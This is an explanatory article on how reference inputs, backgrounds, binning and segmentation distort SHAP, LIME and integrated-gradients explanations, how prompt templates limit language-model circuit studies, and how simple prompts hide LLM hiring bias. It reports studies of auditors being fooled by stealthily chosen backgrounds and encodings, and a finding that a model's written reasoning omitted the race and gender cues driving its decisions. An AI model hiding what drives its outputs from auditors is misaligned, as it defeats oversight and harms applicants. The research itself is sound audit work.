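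Other references have blind spots too. A blurred copy of the input favours fine detail, because smooth areas barely change when blurred, and random noise sometimes matches a pixel by chance. Sturmfels and colleagues find no single best reference. The usual test for choosing one deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls, but it also requires a choice of what to replace them with, and the blurred reference did especially well when the replacement was blurring. The choice of reference affects such scores. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients scored 0.156 on 500 ImageNet pictures with an all-zero reference, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy (higher is better).

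### What zero stands for

Many implementations use zeros as the default reference, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls "often pathological". Whether zero means black depends on how the pipeline encodes pictures. Suppose the one-pixel pipeline subtracts 1 from every brightness, so black is −1 and white is 0. A model with f = −x then gives every picture the same output as before. But zero now means white, so the black mark scores (−1 − 0) × (−1) = 1 instead of 0.

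Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that classified handwritten digits. One received digits encoded from 0 to 1. The other received the same digits encoded from −1 to 0, and differed only in the constants of its first layer, which the researchers had adjusted to cancel the shift. The two networks had identical outputs and gradients, but integrated gradients with a zero reference produced different heatmaps for them, as did multiplying the gradient by the input. The integrated gradients heatmaps matched when the reference was the darkest value in the data. When the researchers shifted the pictures by a chequered pattern instead of a constant, the integrated gradients heatmaps differed with both references.

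An auditor can avoid this failure by choosing an ordinary picture as the reference and preprocessing it the same way as the input. If the pipeline adds a pattern m to both the input x and the reference r, then (x + m) − (r + m) = x − r, and the heatmap stays the same whatever m is. The darkest-value reference failed because a uniform picture in the chequered encoding corresponds to a chequered picture in the original encoding.

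Some methods have no setting for the reference input. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that layer-wise relevance propagation and Gradient × Input implicitly use zero as the reference unless modified. These methods automatically give an input value of zero a score of zero, for the same reason that an inactive "tag neuron" scores zero on a clean picture.

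### Shapley values and the comparison group

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as players and the output as the winnings. A feature's score is the change in output when it joins the features already known, averaged over every order in which the features could join. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates these scores. A model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP fills in the values not yet known from a background sample of other cases.

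An example in Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, shows how much the background matters. A removals company uses a model that recommends an applicant (output 1) only if he is male and good at lifting. Among its applicants, 90 per cent are men and 50 per cent are good lifters, all of them men. The applicant to explain is a man who lifts well. KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, fills in an unknown feature from the background without regard to the known one, which gives these average outputs:

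| Known about the applicant | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Male | 0.5 |
| Lifts well | 0.9 |
| Male and lifts well | 1.0 |

With two features there are only two orders, so

score of being male = ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1.0 − 0.9)] = 0.05

score of lifting well = ½ × [(0.9 − 0.5) + (1.0 − 0.5)] = 0.45

The model treats the two requirements identically, but lifting gets nine times as much credit as sex. Most background cases are men, so learning that this applicant is male changes the model's expected output little. If every background case were a man, sex would get zero credit. If the background contained the four combinations of sex and lifting equally often, each feature would get 0.375.

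Another version of SHAP fills in unknown features with values that fit the known ones. Merrick and Taly apply it to a cruder model that recommends every man and no women. Sex and lifting ability each score 0.05, although the model doesn't use lifting ability. Lifting ability gets credit because every good lifter in the pool is a man. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore see only half of an already small score.

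The hypothetical skin classifier adds 0.4 to its output when a photograph shows an ink mark. If a share q of the background photographs carry ink, KernelSHAP gives the ink on a marked photograph a score of 0.4 × (1 − q). If the background photographs come from a clinic that marks 90 per cent of lesions, the score falls to 0.04, even though erasing the ink would still lower the output by 0.4.

*RelShap* (2026) states that the choice of background has negligible impact when the training data and the full data have similar distributions. That is reasonable advice for choosing between those two sets, but a clinic's training data and full data may both be 90 per cent inked, and the ink would score about 0.04 with either. Small backgrounds also add random variation. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) changed the background sample ten times for one test case in each of four time-series datasets, and KernelSHAP's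 scores varied the most of the methods compared.

### Binned ages and merged races

Even in a table, where a column such as age already means something, someone has to decide whether to record age in years, in decades or as "under 50" and "50 and over". Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested such choices on two sets of survey records from Virginia. The task in ACS Income, which covers 46,144 people, is to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The task in ACS Public Coverage, which covers 25,524 people, is to predict whether each person has public health insurance.

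They first changed the encoding and trained a new classifier for each one. On ACS Income, age mattered less as its bins became fewer and wider. Its rank among the features moved by as many as 20 positions for some people, and it often dropped three to five positions when it had ranked first. Reducing race to "white" and "everyone else" barely lowered race's average score, but made it the top feature for far fewer people.

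These retrained models do not show that SHAP concealed anything. A classifier trained on two age bins can't tell a 30-year-old from a 49-year-old, so a lower score for age may be correct. The shift of 20 positions can also mislead, since ACS Income has only eight features. So large a shift is possible only because Hwang and colleagues gave each category, such as each occupation, its own column and ranked every column separately.

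Binning can hide reliance on age when the deployed model uses exact ages and only the explanation uses bins. For one person in the ACS Income dataset, age was the most important feature. When Hwang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed but divided age into 12 equal ranges and replaced the person's age with the median of its range, age fell to fifth place.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) proves that, for KernelSHAP, putting a binning step in front of a fixed model is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model after replacing the person's age with the bin's representative value and binning the ages in the background data. As in the cropping example, the audit has its own pipeline. One of Patel's schemes replaces every age from 44 to 90 with 67, so a 50-year-old and a 70-year-old who were otherwise alike would get identical explanations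 even if the model treated people over 65 differently.

Patel's experiment also covers LIME, another common explanation method. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Both SHAP and LIME use random sampling, so Patel first measured how much each explanation changed when only the random seed changed.

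The model was a random forest trained to predict income from 1994 US census records in the UCI Adult dataset. Patel explained its predictions for the same 120 people with exact ages and with ages binned in six ways. In the table, a "large" change is one bigger than 95 per cent of the changes from rerunning SHAP. The last two columns divide the median change in the age score by the median change from a rerun.

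| Age bins | Predictions that flipped | Large SHAP change, same prediction | Median SHAP change, in probability | SHAP change ÷ rerun noise | LIME change ÷ rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 5.8% | 94% | 0.0215 | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 1.7% | 73% | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 of equal width | 0.8% | 52% | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 of equal size | 1.7% | 90% | 0.0062 | 17 | 1.2 |
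| 5 of equal size | 3.3% | 85% | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 of equal size | 0.8% | 45% | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.10 |

In five of the six encoding schemes, most people got a clearly different SHAP score for age while their prediction stayed the same. Checking that predictions stay the same after a change of encoding therefore doesn't show that the explanations do too. But the differences were judged against SHAP's very small random noise, so even small ones counted as clear. With ten bins of equal size, the median change was less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would hardly affect anyone's view of the model. Only the scheme with three equal-width bins produced a median change of about two percentage points.

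Binning age barely changed the feature rankings. The median rank correlation between explanations with exact and binned ages was at least 0.979, and the same three features typically stayed at the top. For LIME, this correlation was at least 0.986 under every binning, compared with 0.944 between two runs on unchanged data, so rerunning LIME changed its rankings more than binning age did. This comparison slightly favors binning, because the exact and binned runs shared random seeds and the reruns did not.

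Patel's stable rankings are compatible with the larger movements that Hwang and colleagues found, because Patel froze the model and kept each category as a single feature, which left fewer ranks to move between. Patel also tested only one model, one dataset and one binned feature. LIME's small response to binning does not make it a safer choice. Patel suggests that noise may mask a real effect, or that LIME's linear fit may smooth over the steps between bins. Patel also had to switch off LIME's default setting, which divides every continuous feature into quartiles and would bin age even if an auditor had not chosen to.

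### Segments that split or swallow a cue

For pictures, LIME usually scores segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels. It makes copies of the picture, covers a random selection of segments in each copy with a fixed colour, and fits a linear model that predicts the original model's output from which segments were visible. A cue can therefore be scored only as part of the segments that contain it, which probably also explains why SHAP had trouble with the bright lines in Sun and colleagues' chest X-rays.

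Suppose a classifier recognises a document by a printed code, but only when the whole code is visible, and the segmentation cuts the code into four. LIME makes many copies of the page and hides each segment in about half of them. Of the copies that show a given quarter of the code, only about one in eight also shows the other three. If we ignore the extra weight LIME gives to copies close to the original, each quarter therefore gets about an eighth of the score that the code would get as a single segment. On a page with a hundred segments, readers can easily overlook four with such reduced scores.

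In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. Many of the documents carry identification codes that give away their category. According to earlier work they cite, these codes affect 25 to 50 per cent of predictions, and obscuring them substantially reduces classifiers' accuracy.

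The researchers trained a classifier and explained 60 of its predictions twice with LIME. One version used SLIC, which groups pixels by colour and position and works well on ordinary photographs. The other used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. The code was the most important region in 15 documents when LIME used text boxes, but it ranked in the top five in only five of those 15 when LIME used SLIC. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and in one case it ranked 71st, so an auditor looking at the highest-scoring segments would not have seen it.

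Telnoff and colleagues attribute the code's low ranks to segments that merge it with its surroundings and so dilute its score. Merging alone shouldn't do that, since a segment containing the whole code plus some blank paper would still get all of the code's credit. Splitting the code across segments, or merging it with surroundings that push the output the other way, would better explain the low ranks. The comparison also starts from documents where text boxes had already ranked the code first, and Telnoff and colleagues do not report how often SLIC ranked it first when text boxes did not. Still, the code was in every input, and the segmentation alone determined whether it was easy to find.

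Text boxes are a good choice here partly because the researchers already knew that the shortcut was a piece of text. Used alone, they leave out everything outside them, so if a classifier recognised invoices by their ruled lines, the explanation would still consist entirely of words. Adding finer segments does not solve the problem, because it makes the explanations less stable. When the researchers combined the text boxes with a grid of 300 cells, the rank correlation between repeated runs fell from 0.93 to 0.62, because LIME had to estimate many more scores from the same number of copies.

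### Accidental and deliberate concealment

An auditor who keeps the default reference, background or segments can miss a cue by accident, but someone who wants a model to look fair can also choose these settings deliberately. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) examined how a company could do this by choosing which background cases the auditor receives, without changing its model. On four public datasets, they tried to hide a model's reliance on race, sex, age or a community's racial make-up. The sensitive feature's score fell by a median of about 90 per cent on two datasets and 50 per cent on the other two. Statistical tests comparing the model's outputs on the selected cases with its outputs on the full data consistently failed to detect the selection.

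Hwang and colleagues did the equivalent with encodings, searching for age bins that lowered age in the ranking. As a check, they counted how often the new scores still added up to the original prediction. They did so in 89 to 95 per cent of cases on ACS Income and 94 to 97 per cent on ACS Public Coverage, depending on the number of bins. Merging white and black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero on ACS Public Coverage, and 98 per cent of explanations passed the check. One passage of the paper says the classifier in this experiment was trained on the altered data, but the set-up says it was trained on the original data and then kept fixed.

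Both studies are demonstrations, and neither reports a company that has done this. Both manipulations require the auditor to accept data the company has prepared. In the first, the company supplies the background for privacy reasons, and in the second it supplies already encoded records. An auditor can prevent both by drawing the background at random and sending raw records through the deployed pipeline. Shortcuts hidden by accident are easier to catch because nobody has chosen the settings to survive a check, so repeating the explanation with another reference or segmentation may expose them.

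### When a different reference is a different question

Mamalakis and colleagues argue that depending on a reference is useful, as long as researchers choose it knowingly. Even in a linear model, a feature's contribution is w × (x − r), where w is its weight, x its value and r its reference value, so the contribution is undefined without a reference. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this to research on how people explain events. They answer questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", and in these explanation methods the reference is Q.

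Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on climate simulations to estimate the global average temperature from a map of one year, ignoring natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For a simulated 2022 it gave 15.4°C. They explained that single output against four references:

| Reference | Output for the reference | Question | Regions with the most credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | Why is 2022 not at freezing point? | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N |
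| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | Why is 2022 warmer than then? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | Why is 2022 cooler than 2025? | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | Why is 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps for each reference, so the maps differ between references because each reference makes a different comparison, not because the methods are unreliable. The Himalayas matter a great deal in the comparison with the nineteenth century but little in the comparison with zero. Someone studying global warming who kept the default reference of zero would have overlooked them.

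The argument holds when the researchers state the reference and it matches their question. They can reasonably ask why a photograph scored higher than the clinic's other marked photographs, and ink should not be part of the answer. But an auditor who asks whether the skin classifier relies on ink needs a reference without ink. A score of 0.04 from a background that is 90 per cent inked would not settle that question.

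For classifiers, Mamalakis and colleagues think that one reference should be enough, provided that it contains no information about any class. This is hard to judge by eye, because the model may respond to an input that looks empty to a person. The one-pixel model, for example, gives a black picture the highest possible output. Running the model on the reference is an easy way to catch this, since a strong prediction means that the reference contains something the model responds to. A neutral prediction is weaker evidence that the reference contains nothing of the kind, because two cues in it may cancel out.

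## Prompt templates in studies of language model circuits

Circuit studies also depend on a reference input. To find the components that a language model uses for a task, researchers compare how it processes a prompt and a reference prompt that differs in one word. The comparison leaves out whatever the two prompts share. The pairs usually come from a prompt template, fixed wording with slots to fill, so the template limits which cues a study can find.

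### How researchers find a circuit

A language model consists largely of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. A connection feeds one component's output into a later component. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of these studies use, has 32,491 connections.

Suppose the task is subject-verb agreement, and the output of interest is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural ones. The model gives 0.6 after "The book on the table" and −0.2 after "The books on the table". Researchers find the circuit in four steps:

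1. They run the model on both prompts and record the activations.
2. They run the "book" prompt again, but swap the activation on one connection for the one recorded from the "books" prompt. If the output falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the connection gets a score of 0.1.
3. They repeat this for every connection and average the scores over many pairs of prompts.
4. They keep the highest-scoring connections, often a few per cent of the total.

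Swapping connections one at a time is slow, so most of the studies below estimate all the scores at once with integrated gradients or a similar method, using the second prompt as the reference.

To test the circuit, researchers freeze every other connection at its "books" value and run the "book" prompt through the connections they kept. Faithfulness is the circuit's change in output divided by the full model's change. If the circuit gives 0.52, its faithfulness is

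(0.52 − (−0.2)) / (0.6 − (−0.2)) = 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9

A perfect score is 1. A circuit that doesn't move the output scores 0, one that moves it the wrong way scores below 0, and one that overshoots scores above 1.

The faithfulness ratio is unreliable when the full model's change in output is small. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives an example from a multiple-choice marketing question. The full model's output rose only from −0.16 to −0.04, while the circuit's rose to 0.10, so the circuit's faithfulness was about 2.2.

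Researchers have good reasons for using templates. If the only difference between two prompts is "book" versus "books", that word must cause any difference in the output. Templates also make it easy to generate thousands of pairs with known answers, and to keep both prompts the same length so that researchers can swap activations word by word. Tests for hiring bias and training sets for probes often use templates too, and have related problems.

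### What matched prompts leave out

Linhardt and colleagues' film-review classifier used a stock sentence as evidence that a review was positive. A simpler, hypothetical version outputs 0.2 + 0.5 × praise + 0.3 × stock sentence, with separate components detecting the praise and the sentence. A researcher studies this version with the template "The film was [brilliant/dreadful]".

The full model's output changes by 0.5 between the two prompts. The output of a circuit containing only the praise components also changes by 0.5, so its faithfulness is 1. Adding the stock sentence to both prompts doesn't reveal the model's reliance on it. The components that detect the sentence have the same activations on both prompts, so their scores are zero, and freezing them preserves their contribution of 0.3, which keeps the circuit's faithfulness at 1.

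The omission appears only when the two prompts differ in the stock sentence itself. The full model's output then changes by 0.3 while the circuit's output does not change, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0. This method identifies the components that detect a cue only if the cue differs between the paired prompts. Components that combine the cue with the changed word are an exception, because their activations can differ even when the cue is the same in both prompts.

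### Overlap between templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested whether a model uses the same circuit for different templates. For each task, they took 1,000 samples written in various templates and found a separate circuit for each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. If two circuits have 800 connections each and share 200, their overlap is 200 / 1,400, or 0.14.

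For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits for templates in the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits for templates in different groups hardly overlapped. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks.

The near-zero overlap may partly reflect how broadly Wu and colleagues define the task, though they don't test this explanation. In some of their templates, the noun that decides the verb is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent", which might continue "likes". In others, such as "The teacher next to the parents", it comes earlier, so attention heads have to carry the information forward. These are different tasks for the model, even though both are subject-verb agreement.

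Low overlap between circuits is also weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were in the model's training data. The model had to continue a repeated sequence, producing D after A B C D … A B C. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency band generally helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, a core shared across most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

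Even repeated searches within the same frequency band returned different circuits. A model often has several routes that can perform the same task, and small differences in the data can determine which one the search keeps. The study didn't vary templates, so it doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, but it shows why researchers should test each circuit on the prompts used to find the others before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

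Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, compared with 0.56 when they randomly resampled the original data. These averages suggest that paraphrasing doesn't change circuits dramatically, although Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that it can. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, where Wu and colleagues found the clearest split. Each circuit also came from a whole dataset, which may hide differences between individual sentences.

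### Testing a circuit on another wording

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, then scored it on 200 test prompts from other variants of the same task. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In the names task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the boxes task, it reads a list such as "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H" and then completes "Box E contains the" with "fan".

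Each score in the table below is the faithfulness of a circuit made from the top 5 per cent of connections. The output is the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. A circuit's score on another wording means little alone, so the table sets it beside the score of the circuit found on that wording. Rai and colleagues count a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit scores lower by more than a noise margin, which they estimate by resampling the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. These are the seven:

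| Model | Wording A | Wording B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | A's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | "Person X", "Person Y" | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Llama | Names | "Person X", "Person Y" | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | Names | "Person X", "Person Y" | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Llama | Three names | Two names and extra text | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
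| Llama | First box | Eighth box | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Qwen | Third box | Eighth box | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Qwen | Fourth box | Eighth box | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Rai and colleagues regard these pairs as their strongest evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms, but some pairs are weaker evidence than others. Qwen's eighth-box circuit scores 0.96 on the third box, which counts as a failure only because the third-box circuit overshoots the perfect score of 1, reaching 1.08. The eighth-box circuit's score is closer to 1. Only three pairs have shortfalls of more than 10 points in both directions without any such overshoot: names against letters in GPT-2 small and Llama, and first against eighth box in Llama.

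The noise margin also covers only the variation from the choice of test prompts. Finding the circuit again from 600 new prompts would add more. When Rai and colleagues found circuits from two separate halves of the same variant, the circuits overlapped by only 0.58, compared with 0.30 to 0.48 for the seven pairs.

Faithfulness is itself an imperfect measure. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared equal-sized circuits from four search methods. Its main score measured how closely a circuit's whole output distribution matched the full model's. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score gave the full model's answer less often on new prompts. One reason is that freezing the rest of the network gives the circuit unusual inputs. Small differences in faithfulness between prompt wordings are therefore weak evidence.

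The larger gaps are harder to dismiss. In Qwen, the circuit found by asking about the first box scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scores 0.93. A researcher who asked only about the first box would find a circuit that leaves out much of what the model uses for the eighth.

Some changes of wording make no difference. Llama's circuit for "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" scores 0.98 and 1.01 on two other phrasings of the sum, and circuits transfer in both directions for all nine pairs in a sequence-completion task. The overall count also depends heavily on the boxes task, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs.

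### From a missing component to a hidden shortcut

Researchers audit a model on prompts built from a template, but a deployed model receives whatever its users write. A circuit can be highly faithful on the templated prompts and still omit components that the model uses on real text. If a shortcut depends on those components, researchers will not see it in the circuit, and engineers who edit the circuit to correct the model's behaviour may leave the shortcut intact.

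Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to a prompt from another template, "The teachers the parent". The full model's preference for the right verb on the second prompt was 0.12. With the borrowed circuit it was −0.22, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction. But they don't report the starting value, the output on the matching prompt "The teachers the parents". That value should be negative, since a plural noun favours the other verb. If it was already about −0.22, the circuit did nothing. The circuit failed in either case, but it pushed the model in the wrong direction only if the starting value was above −0.22.

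In these studies, circuits vary between templates, mostly in small models and on simple tasks. This doesn't show a hidden shortcut, because the components a circuit omits might not implement one. A direct test would be to train a model with a known shortcut, find a circuit using a template without the shortcut's cue, and check whether the circuit fails on text that contains the cue.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the closest experiment, as a control to check that their method could detect real differences. They trained small models to either copy a word from earlier in the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six models, they first disabled components and confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Their search then found circuits that differed in both structure and function. So circuit discovery can reveal that a model uses different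 circuits depending on a cue, at least in small models and when researchers know which cue to vary.

### Circuits for natural questions

Wu and Barez look for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, because circuits for standard tasks don't explain its answers to ordinary users. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 connections, on exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. On average, a circuit with 1.3 per cent of the connections, or about 5,000, recovered roughly 60 per cent of the model's performance on a question. They used a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises overshooting as much as falling short, to avoid relying on an unstable ratio.

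Wu and Barez's method removes the template but still uses a reference prompt, which they create by removing the key fact or wording that guides the model to its answer. If they remove a symptom from a medical question, comparing the two prompts shows how the model responds to that symptom. An irrelevant cue elsewhere in the question stays in both prompts, so the comparison still misses components that respond only to that cue. Components the circuit omits could also account for much of the 40 per cent of performance that it does not recover.

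They also report a case from the names task in which the circuit found on one prompt failed to reproduce the model's answer, while circuits found on paraphrases of that prompt succeeded. A difference between two prompts' circuits may therefore come from a failed search rather than from the model.

### Smaller circuits or no single circuit

Researchers can address template dependence by describing circuits for particular prompts or groups of prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for each prompt and then group similar circuits. On the names task, GPT-2 small's circuits group by which name comes first, while Pythia-160M's group by finer details of wording.

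Franco and colleagues show that the same component can work differently in two templates. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four attention heads mark "Kelly" as the second item, and a later head uses that mark to select it. When the answer is the first name, the same later head relies on more general signs of sentence structure. A list of components would not show this difference. Another language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive.

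Rai and colleagues' results complicate this account. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts with the answer second scores 0.55 on prompts with the answer first, close to the 0.59 scored by those prompts' own circuit. The answer-first circuit scores 0.52 on answer-second prompts, compared with 0.85 for their own circuit. The two mechanisms may therefore overlap considerably.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. For the seven pairs in the table, this mostly separated the two wordings, although the researchers had set the number of groups in advance. For the other pairs, the results were not consistently more structured than those from random groups.

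Pooling many templates into one search has a different drawback, because a good score across them doesn't show that a model has one way of doing the task. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions, the resulting circuit in Llama scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The pooled circuit was faithful to both because it combined parts of two different circuits.

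Wu and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since no one can test every possible template. They also examined models trained to have few nonzero parameters, which other researchers had found to have smaller task circuits. These models still used different circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues suggest using the overlap between template circuits to judge how far to trust an edit to the model. Scoring each circuit on the other templates is probably a better guide, because interchangeable circuits often look different.

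## Simplified prompts in tests for hiring bias

A template hides a cue that never varies between its prompts. Test prompts can also vary a cue and still hide its effect if they lack the surrounding text that makes the model respond to the cue. The main example comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, where language models treated Black and White job applicants almost alike in a short, standard test, but quite differently once the prompt described a real company.

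### The simple test and the realistic one

Tests for hiring bias usually copy a field experiment in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Karvonen and Marks used about 110 résumés of IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. The model acted as a screening agent and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether to interview the applicant. The prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of principles.

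The realistic version added a company's name, job locations and several pages about its culture, copied from its careers site. Some versions also stated that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants, and instructed the model to accept roughly the top 10 per cent.

The table gives the gaps in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, for the simple test and for the version with Meta's details but no selection rule. A positive number means a higher rate for Black applicants or women. Karvonen and Marks show their 95 per cent intervals on charts without printing the values, so the margins of error here are calculated from their acceptance rates. The calculation doesn't account for the pairing of résumés, so these margins are probably wider than the originals. The margins for gender are about the same size as those for race.

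| Model | Race, simple | Race, realistic | Gender, simple | Gender, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 ± 3.1 | 11.6 ± 4.5 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 ± 3.3 | 10.3 ± 4.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 ± 3.4 | 8.9 ± 4.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 ± 3.7 | 8.4 ± 4.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 ± 4.0 | 6.6 ± 4.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 ± 2.4 | 3.8 ± 3.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
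| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 ± 2.0 | 2.1 ± 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The paper's headline figure of 12 points is Mistral's average, and with one of the four instructions its gap was 14.9 points. Subtracting the gap in the simple test from the gap in the realistic one, as in a crossed design, gives the amount of bias that the simple prompt hid. For Mistral, this is 9.7 points, give or take 5.5. GPT-4o is a partial exception because it already favoured women by nearly 4 points in the simple test.

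Both sets of intervals treat the four instructions as independent samples, although all four use the same résumés. This makes the intervals somewhat too narrow, and the smaller gaps in the table could easily be noise. The gaps for Mistral and Gemma-3 12B are much less likely to be noise.

### What the added text changed

Part of the increase may come from the lower acceptance rate. Mistral accepted 87 per cent of applicants in the simple test and only 40 per cent with Meta's details. When a model accepts nearly everyone, acceptance rates can't differ much between names.

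In the simple test, a Black name raised Mistral's acceptance rate from 85.9 to 87.9 per cent, which multiplies the odds of an interview by about 1.19. In the realistic test, the rate for White applicants was 33.9 per cent. Multiplying those odds by the same amount would give Black applicants a rate of 37.9 per cent, a gap of 4 points instead of the observed 11.6. The lower acceptance rate therefore probably explains some of the growth in the gap, but the company text also seems to have strengthened the model's response to names. The gap in the simple test is too imprecise to show exactly how much each contributed. An auditor could reduce the problem by recording the probability the model gives to "Yes" instead of just its answer.

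The effect of the added text also depended on the answer format. With Meta's details in the prompt, when models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 for GPT-4o. Karvonen and Marks describe this as no measurable bias, which seems generous for GPT-4o. Adding the selection rule raised the gaps to 7.2, 7.7 and 4.6 points.

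The researchers suspected that statements about diversity in the company text determined the direction of the gaps, so they deleted the section of Meta's page that contained most of those statements. The gaps stayed about the same size. They also found gaps in the same direction with text from Palantir, but this is weaker evidence because Palantir's page asks for people with "a wide range of backgrounds". It is unclear which part of the remaining text matters, because they added the company name, locations and culture text together.

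Even the "realistic" prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and none of the results came from an employer's own system. The models also didn't follow the selection rule closely. Given General Motors' details and the rule, Mistral still accepted about 65 per cent of applicants. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under the same rule, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced it in that test.

### Résumés without names

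An employer might try to solve the problem by removing names before the model reads the résumés. Karvonen and Marks tested this with the four open models. They left the names out and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni technology network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White.

With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B both favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points, and the other two models did so by 2 to 3 points. An auditor who varied only the names would have concluded that removing names fixes the problem, because they would not have tested the effect of the college.

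An applicant's college reveals more than race. Karvonen and Marks matched the colleges by city and broad academic standing, but they may still differ in prestige or in the subjects they are known for. Morehouse is a men's college, so listing it also reveals the applicant's gender. The best evidence that race caused the gap is that the intervention inside the models, described below, removed most of it.

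### Reasoning that leaves out the cue

A model's written reasoning is another kind of explanation, and it did not reveal the reliance on race or gender. Karvonen and Marks searched this reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, in conditions where interview rates clearly differed between groups, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a factor. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4 with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the applicant's identity, but it never mentioned this effect in its reasoning.

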